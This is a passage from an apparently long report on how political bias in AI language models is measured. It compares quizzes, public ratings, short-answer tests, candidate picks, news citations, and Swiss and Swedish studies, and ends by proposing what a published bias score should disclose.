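The report gives the share of left-leaning choices both with and without adjusting for length and figures because the two shares have different uses. The adjusted share is better for judging the annotators, who may have preferred the left-leaning answers partly because they were better supported. The unadjusted share is better for predicting how the model will behave because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that had nothing to do with why people chose an answer.

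The last row matters most if an audit finds nothing. An auditor can estimate it from the number of comparisons, then check it by planting a lean of known size in a copy of the data and seeing whether the method finds it. With Lantern's 270 comparisons, an audit would usually miss a panel that chose the left-leaning answer 55% of the time. Yet in the simplified two-answer example earlier, training turned a 55% preference into odds of about 7 to 1. Detecting a 55% preference four times out of five would take about 800 comparisons between opposing answers. Testing the reward model is a better way to find small leans, because an auditor with access to it can write as many matched essays as the test requires.

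## Do different tests of political bias agree?

Most outsiders will never see a developer's preference data or reward model, so they test the finished model instead. In 2026, two such tests produced different results for OpenAI's model. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported for the Washington Post that it gave the most one-sided answers of the six models the newspaper tested. Three months later, a Swedish team found that OpenAI's model stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. If a developer publishes a score from only one test, readers therefore can't tell what another test would have shown.

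If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, a property that *BenchBrowser* (2026) calls convergent validity. Tests of political bias can agree on which way models lean but disagree on how far they lean or which model leans most.

### Political quizzes

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. David Rozado gave 11 of these quizzes to 24 models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most of the models came out left of centre. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this consistency to justify relying on a single quiz, the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly people agree with 62 statements. But most of the models Rozado tested came out as centrist on one of his 11 quizzes, the Nolan Test, so whether a model counts as leaning depends partly on where a quiz's author put the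 centre.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to choose one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how the researchers forced a choice, how the statements were worded, and whether the models could write at length. Forcing a choice also partly tests how easily a model can be pushed into answering. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that most chatbots' guardrails against political answers were easy to get around, with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 as the exceptions.

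The usual remedy is to ask each question in many ways, many times, and average the results. Suppose a model agrees with "The government should raise the minimum wage" 90% of the time, but also agrees with "The government should not raise the minimum wage" 60% of the time. It then supports a rise in 90% of its answers to the first version and 40% of its answers to the second, or 65% on average. The other 25 points of apparent support came from a habit of agreeing, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists among the known artefacts of multiple-choice tests. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of chance variation in the answers. An estimate of 65% has a margin of error of about 21 points with 20 answers, and about 9 points with 100.

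Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, took this approach much further. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 set-ups each, varying the language, instructions, framing, answer labels and order of the options. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision and with several assigned personas. Reversing the options and their labels in turn cancels out the effect of always picking the first option, which would otherwise give a model a score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10.

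As with base models, a score near the centre may not mean that a model is moderate. The smallest model, a version of Gemma 3, scored near the centre, but its answers pointed left half the time, as random answers would. The largest Gemma's answers on economics pointed left 71% of the time. When the researchers told that model to be a centrist, the share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only to 64%. A developer could therefore move its model's score on such a quiz towards the centre by teaching the model to answer "agree" instead of "strongly agree".

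Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian after this averaging, so wording alone doesn't explain the lean Rozado found. However, Debevc and colleagues didn't include negated statements, so a tendency to agree with statements could still affect the models' scores.

Wording may also matter less when the aim is to compare models. According to a summary in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while phrasing explained under 2%. That supports comparing models on one quiz, but it doesn't show that another kind of test would rank them the same way.

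### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge models' answers instead of using a quiz's scoring key. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

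*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. xAI's came second, despite the company's promise of unbiased answers. Averaged over all respondents, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

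The researchers also told models to be neutral. People then saw less bias, rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so a developer might improve a model's ratings partly by training it to sound careful.

People may see a correct answer as slanted, as Hall acknowledges, so a perceived slant is not always a bias. That matters less here because the study mostly concerned values. For example, when asked whether to abolish the death penalty, an Alibaba model answered yes without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Democrats noticed the slant too, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican hostility to AI companies.

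The ratings don't measure even-handedness, because people didn't see how well a model would have argued the other side. People's verdicts also depend on what they are asked. When Stray and colleagues measured approval instead of slant, they too found a lean in OpenAI's model but almost none in xAI's Grok. The different result for Grok may be due to newer versions of the model as easily as to the method.

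### One set of questions, several scores

The Post reused the 30 questions from that study in 2026 and limited answers to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 80% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides on 93%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends, as in the public's ratings. But DeepSeek, which the public had rated nearly neutral, came close behind OpenAI. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

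OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a likely reason. Its author got similar results with the Post's instructions, then removed the instructions in stages. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions and questions (the Post's figures) | 80.0% | 43.3% |
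| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics. One was "Do not give the essay a title", and the author suspects that the word "essay" made models more likely to argue for one side, although the differences were within the margin of error.

The last step is more debatable. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That rule removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few people would call a model biased for arguing only against such conquest, but a researcher who can choose the rule after seeing the answers could pick one that produces the score they want. Claude was less one-sided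 than GPT-5.5 in every row, so the comparison between the two was much more stable than either model's score.

The author then had two other models apply stricter standards to the answers in the last row. GPT-5.5 showed some preference for the left in 72.6% of them and failed to present right-leaning arguments properly in 21.1%. Overall, 67.4% were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly so. A developer could accurately describe these answers as 16% biased or 73% biased. A commenter on the post explained the difference by pointing out that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy whenever asked to pick one.

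### Candidates and sources

In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. It asked about each race three times, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

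Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. GPT refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok 375 times. Counting every response, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question altogether. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), OpenAI said the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but other companies build products on the version Convovo tested.

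The models also drew on different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant to the models' choice of sources and topics. Convovo's follow-up can't confirm this, because it changed two things at once by turning search off and supplying the candidates' names and parties. Grok also refused all three times in 441 races, so it is unclear whom it would have chosen without those sources.

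Counting the outlets a model cites gives yet another ranking. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets supplied 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets supplied 1.2% or less for all three. By this measure Google's models lean furthest left, although the public rated them the most neutral that year. Both results can be right, because a model can cite a left-leaning newspaper to explain what each side thinks, or a neutral news agency to support a one-sided argument.

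These counts also depend on the cutoff researchers choose. In the citation study, an outlet counted as left-leaning if it scored below −0.33. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), when GPT models checked political claims, 44% to 59% of their answers linked to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact scored −0.3, so the −0.33 cutoff would place it in the centre. A cutoff of −0.25 would place it on the left and change the result substantially.

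### Other countries and languages

Barmettler compared two kinds of Swiss political test on the same models. The first was a questionnaire that candidates fill in before elections. All 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament, and they generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version. The other eight were mostly closest to centre or centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

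The correlation between the two was −0.25. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so the questionnaire may still have some predictive value. The shift towards the centre is better supported because it appeared in all eight models.

Barmettler thinks that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill. Grok 4.20 fits this explanation well, as it voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. But the questionnaire wasn't very abstract. It asked, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It also offered four answers instead of two and included arguments for and against, which the main referendum prompts left out. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between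 the two tests.

Language affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four Swiss languages in 98% of referendums, and Mistral Large in 50%. Barmettler used the government's translations, but many multilingual studies rely on machine translation, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that its errors can change the position a statement expresses. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language usually shifted a model's score by less than a point on a 20-point scale, so language may affect quiz scores less than it affects yes-or-no votes.

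*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's September election, including Grok 4.3 and a ChatGPT model from May, by asking them to write texts rather than give opinions. The models wrote about 148,000 essays, posts and other texts on 107 issues, and the researchers compared the positions in these texts with the Swedish parties' positions. No model clearly favoured a party, and most ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

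OpenAI's model may have done so much better here than in the Post's test because it could use more than 30 words. The middle of Swedish politics is also a different standard from the American one. In neighbouring Denmark, researchers asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and other families to take positions on statements from candidate questionnaires. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that they found chatbots biased and unsuitable for political advice. The Swedish and Danish results seem to differ more because of the method than because of the country.

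### Whether the rankings agree

The table also includes a test by the company Vetto, in which simulated users with different politics put pressure on a model to see whether it holds its position. The version of OpenAI's model varies between rows.

| Test | What it measures | Who judges | OpenAI's result | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss questionnaire (Barmettler) | Agreement with proposals | Comparison with members of parliament | Left of centre | Train milder answers |
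| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Votes on real bills | Comparison with parties' advice | Matched 98% of the results | Train on past results |
| Public ratings (Harrison) | How slanted answers seem | 10,007 Americans | Most slanted of eight companies | Add careful-sounding phrases |
| Short answers (Schaul) | Which side's arguments appear | A reporter | Most one-sided of six models | Add a weak argument for the other side |
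| Swedish texts (Chalmers University of Technology) | Position taken in a text | Comparison with parties' positions | Mostly neutral | Avoid conclusions by default |
| Choice of candidate (林) | Party of the candidate named | Candidate's party label | 97% Democratic | Refuse |
| News sources (*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*) | Leaning of the outlets cited | Existing ratings of outlets | Fewest left-leaning outlets of three companies | Cite news agencies for one-sided claims |
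| Pressure from users (Vetto) | Whether the model holds its position | Four AI models | Fourth of five models | Never take a position |

The tests agree moderately well about the direction of bias. When the quizzes, public ratings and short-answer tests find a lean, it is usually to the left, even in models that their makers advertise as conservative. The tests agree much less about how models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test. In Vetto's, Grok 4.3 came first and Gemini came last, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These results don't contradict each other, because the Post's test measured how well models present both sides and Vetto's measured how well they resist pressure, but a company could call either one a test of political neutrality.

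Sakhawat and colleagues found a similar mismatch within one study. On their quizzes, 96% of models scored as libertarian left, as Barmettler notes. But the same models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, as a right-leaning reader might. The researchers concluded that no single scale is enough to measure political bias.

Changing the grader usually changes a ranking less than changing the test does. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used two AI graders to score how models treat countries in conflict. One gave scores about 2 points higher than the other, but their rankings correlated at 0.93. Graders may matter more for other comparisons, since *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that the choice of AI judge materially affected its results.

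The same test can rank models in a different order when two teams run it differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with another team's on general, non-political tests. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on ten tests but only 0.25 on four that were sensitive to answer format. Only three models appeared in both teams' rankings, so these figures are rough.

### What a published score should include

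Nobody can compare two developers' scores without knowing how each developer obtained its score. A reasonable minimum would be for developers to report six items, shown here for an invented model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release of 5 May 2026, through the developer interface, web search off |
| System prompt | None, then the public app's prompt; full text of both results and the prompt |
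| Prompts | 250 questions, each with four rewordings and a negation; all published, with the rule for choosing topics |
| Grader | A named model from another company; instructions published; agreement with a panel from both parties |
| Repeats | Five answers to each wording; refusals reported separately |
| Uncertainty | One-sided on 12% of questions, with a margin of error of 4 points; direction of the lean also reported |

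The version has to be exact because the political ranking of a company's models can change within a year. "Grok" alone could mean the models that the public rated second most left-leaning in 2025 or the one that recommended Republicans in 2026. The system prompt has to be given in full because even an instruction about essay titles may affect the score. Refusals have to be reported separately because a model can otherwise look balanced by answering only the easy questions.

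Developers are most likely to get the uncertainty wrong. The Post's figure of 80% represents 24 of 30 questions. If those questions are a random sample of what people might ask, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The Post asked each question five times, which was a good check on consistency but provides little evidence about answers to other questions. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 250 different questions.
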